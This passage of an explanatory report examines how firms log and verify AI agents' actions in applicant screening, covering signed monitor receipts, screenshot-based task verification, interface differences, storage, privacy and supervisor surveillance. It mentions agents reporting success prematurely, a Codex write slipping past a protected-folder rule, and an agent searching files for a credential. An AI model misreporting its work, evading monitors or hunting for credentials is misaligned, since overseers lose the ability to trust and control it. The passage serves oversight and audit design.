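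**The action may not have happened.** A CATP receipt proves that the monitor allowed an action, if the reader trusts the computer and the key. In one of Zhou's tests, Codex made a permitted file edit but didn't report to CATP that the edit was complete, so the log recorded the permission but not the edit itself. If the edit had failed, the log could have looked the same. A signed permission to reject application 311 wouldn't show whether the page froze when the agent clicked.

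The agent's own message, such as "Application 311 rejected", doesn't settle the matter either. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, note that agents often report success too early, mistaking the end of their own work for a change in the application. Their system, TaskVM, doesn't close a task until a separate model has checked new screenshots. They define a valid result as:

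Valid(T) ⇔ (S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve)

T is the task, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The screen contents must satisfy both the changes the user wanted and the facts the user wanted to keep. For the recruitment agent, the desired state might be that application 311 has the status "Rejected", and the preserved state that application 312 still has the status "Interview". The verifier also looks for evidence of a change, because the agent might otherwise claim a rejection that somebody else had already entered. Like Claude Code's classifier, the verifier doesn't receive the agent's reasoning.

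In a benchmark of 36 tasks, TaskVM met more of these requirements than agents that worked from a list of steps, but it used more computing power. In a separate study, 37 people supervised the same replayed actions through both TaskVM and a chat interface, and they trusted the agent more with TaskVM. This suggests that the interface itself is reassuring, so only the benchmark is evidence that the checks improve results.

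A screenshot is still limited evidence. The website might show "Rejected" before its server has saved the change, or send the applicant an email that never appears on the screen. The verifier can also misread the page. A confirmation from the recruitment system itself, like the database receipts in Zhu and Wang's design, would be better. If the website doesn't issue receipts, the firm can at least compare the agent's log with the website's history of each application.

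### What each interface leaves in the log

How much of this evidence the firm gets depends on how the agent works:

| Interface | What a good log contains | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Page addresses, screenshots, clicks | What a click changed; text outside the screenshot |
| API | Named fields and the system's reply | What the agent read elsewhere; side effects |
| Terminal | Commands, printed output, exit codes | What a script did; changes it didn't print |

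An API log records the action most clearly. It might contain `set_status(application=311, status="rejected")`, followed by a reply with the new status and the time. A log of clicks is much less clear, as Bechard and colleagues found with their browser agent. But an API log may not show which parts of a long CV the model used, whereas a browser log can show that the second page never appeared on the screen.

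For applicant screening, the best record would combine screenshots of what the agent read, the requests the browser sent when it clicked, and the status from the website afterwards. If the agent works in a terminal, the log also needs a copy of each script as it was when it ran.

Two agents with similar tools can leave different records. Zhou tested a rule that protected a folder called `secrets/`. It stopped a write by Claude Code, whose request had a separate field for the file's location, but missed a write by Codex, which put the location inside a block of text describing the edit. A reviewer who searched the logs by the location field would also miss the Codex write.

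### Storage, private data and staff

Storage is the smallest burden. If the firm screens 20,000 applications a year and keeps 15 screenshots of 500 kilobytes for each, it needs 150 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Signing a 977-byte CATP receipt for each of those 300,000 steps would add about 0.3 gigabytes. CATP's checks and record-keeping added a median of 85 milliseconds per action in Zhou's tests. At that rate, 15 actions would take just over a second longer.

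A bigger problem is that those screenshots may show applicants' photographs, home addresses and disabilities, and the names of other candidates listed at the side of the page. The 2026 amendment confirms that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, and the six-month minimum applies unless that law provides otherwise. The logging duty therefore doesn't allow the firm to keep every screenshot forever.

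Deleting an applicant's details from a record in a chained log is awkward because the record then no longer matches its fingerprint. The usual solution is to store the application separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The firm can then delete the application without affecting the other records. But someone could still test a guess at the deleted text by computing its fingerprint and comparing it with the one in the chain. To prevent this, the firm can add a secret random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, then delete the number along with the application.

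CATP partly works this way. It keeps the full action in a separate file, but the chained record also includes a short summary, which could contain a name. If the separate file is missing, CATP does not export the record as evidence. This is sensible for catching tampering, but a lawful deletion would also make the record unusable as evidence.

Logs can also collect passwords, session cookies and access tokens. An agent might find these by searching the logs, as the PocketOS agent searched its files for a credential. Partly for this reason, CATP records only its own simplified version of a request, not the original. But only the original would show whether the agent passed `a b` as one piece of text or two. A reasonable compromise is to remove known secrets before saving the original request and restrict access to the rest.

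Finally, a log of an agent's work also records what its human supervisors do. It might show that Ilse approved 140 rejections in ten minutes. A reviewer investigating the applicant's complaint needs to know that, because it suggests Ilse didn't read them. But a manager could use the same figures to compare recruiters' speed, which would give the recruiters a reason to approve even faster.

The Act gives staff limited protection against how employers use an agent's logs. According to the text published by activeMind.legal, employers must inform workers' representatives before they use a high-risk system at work. According to the Commission's summary, they must also inform the affected workers. This duty doesn't limit what employers may do with the logs. It also isn't clear whether a recruiter who only supervises the agent counts as affected. National employment law may offer more protection.

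The appliedAI Institute recommends deciding who can read the logs and under what conditions. The firm could replace Ilse's name with a code and let someone outside her department look up the name only after a complaint or an incident. Removing her identity completely would go too far, because the applicant's case may depend on whether she had the time and authority to overrule the agent.
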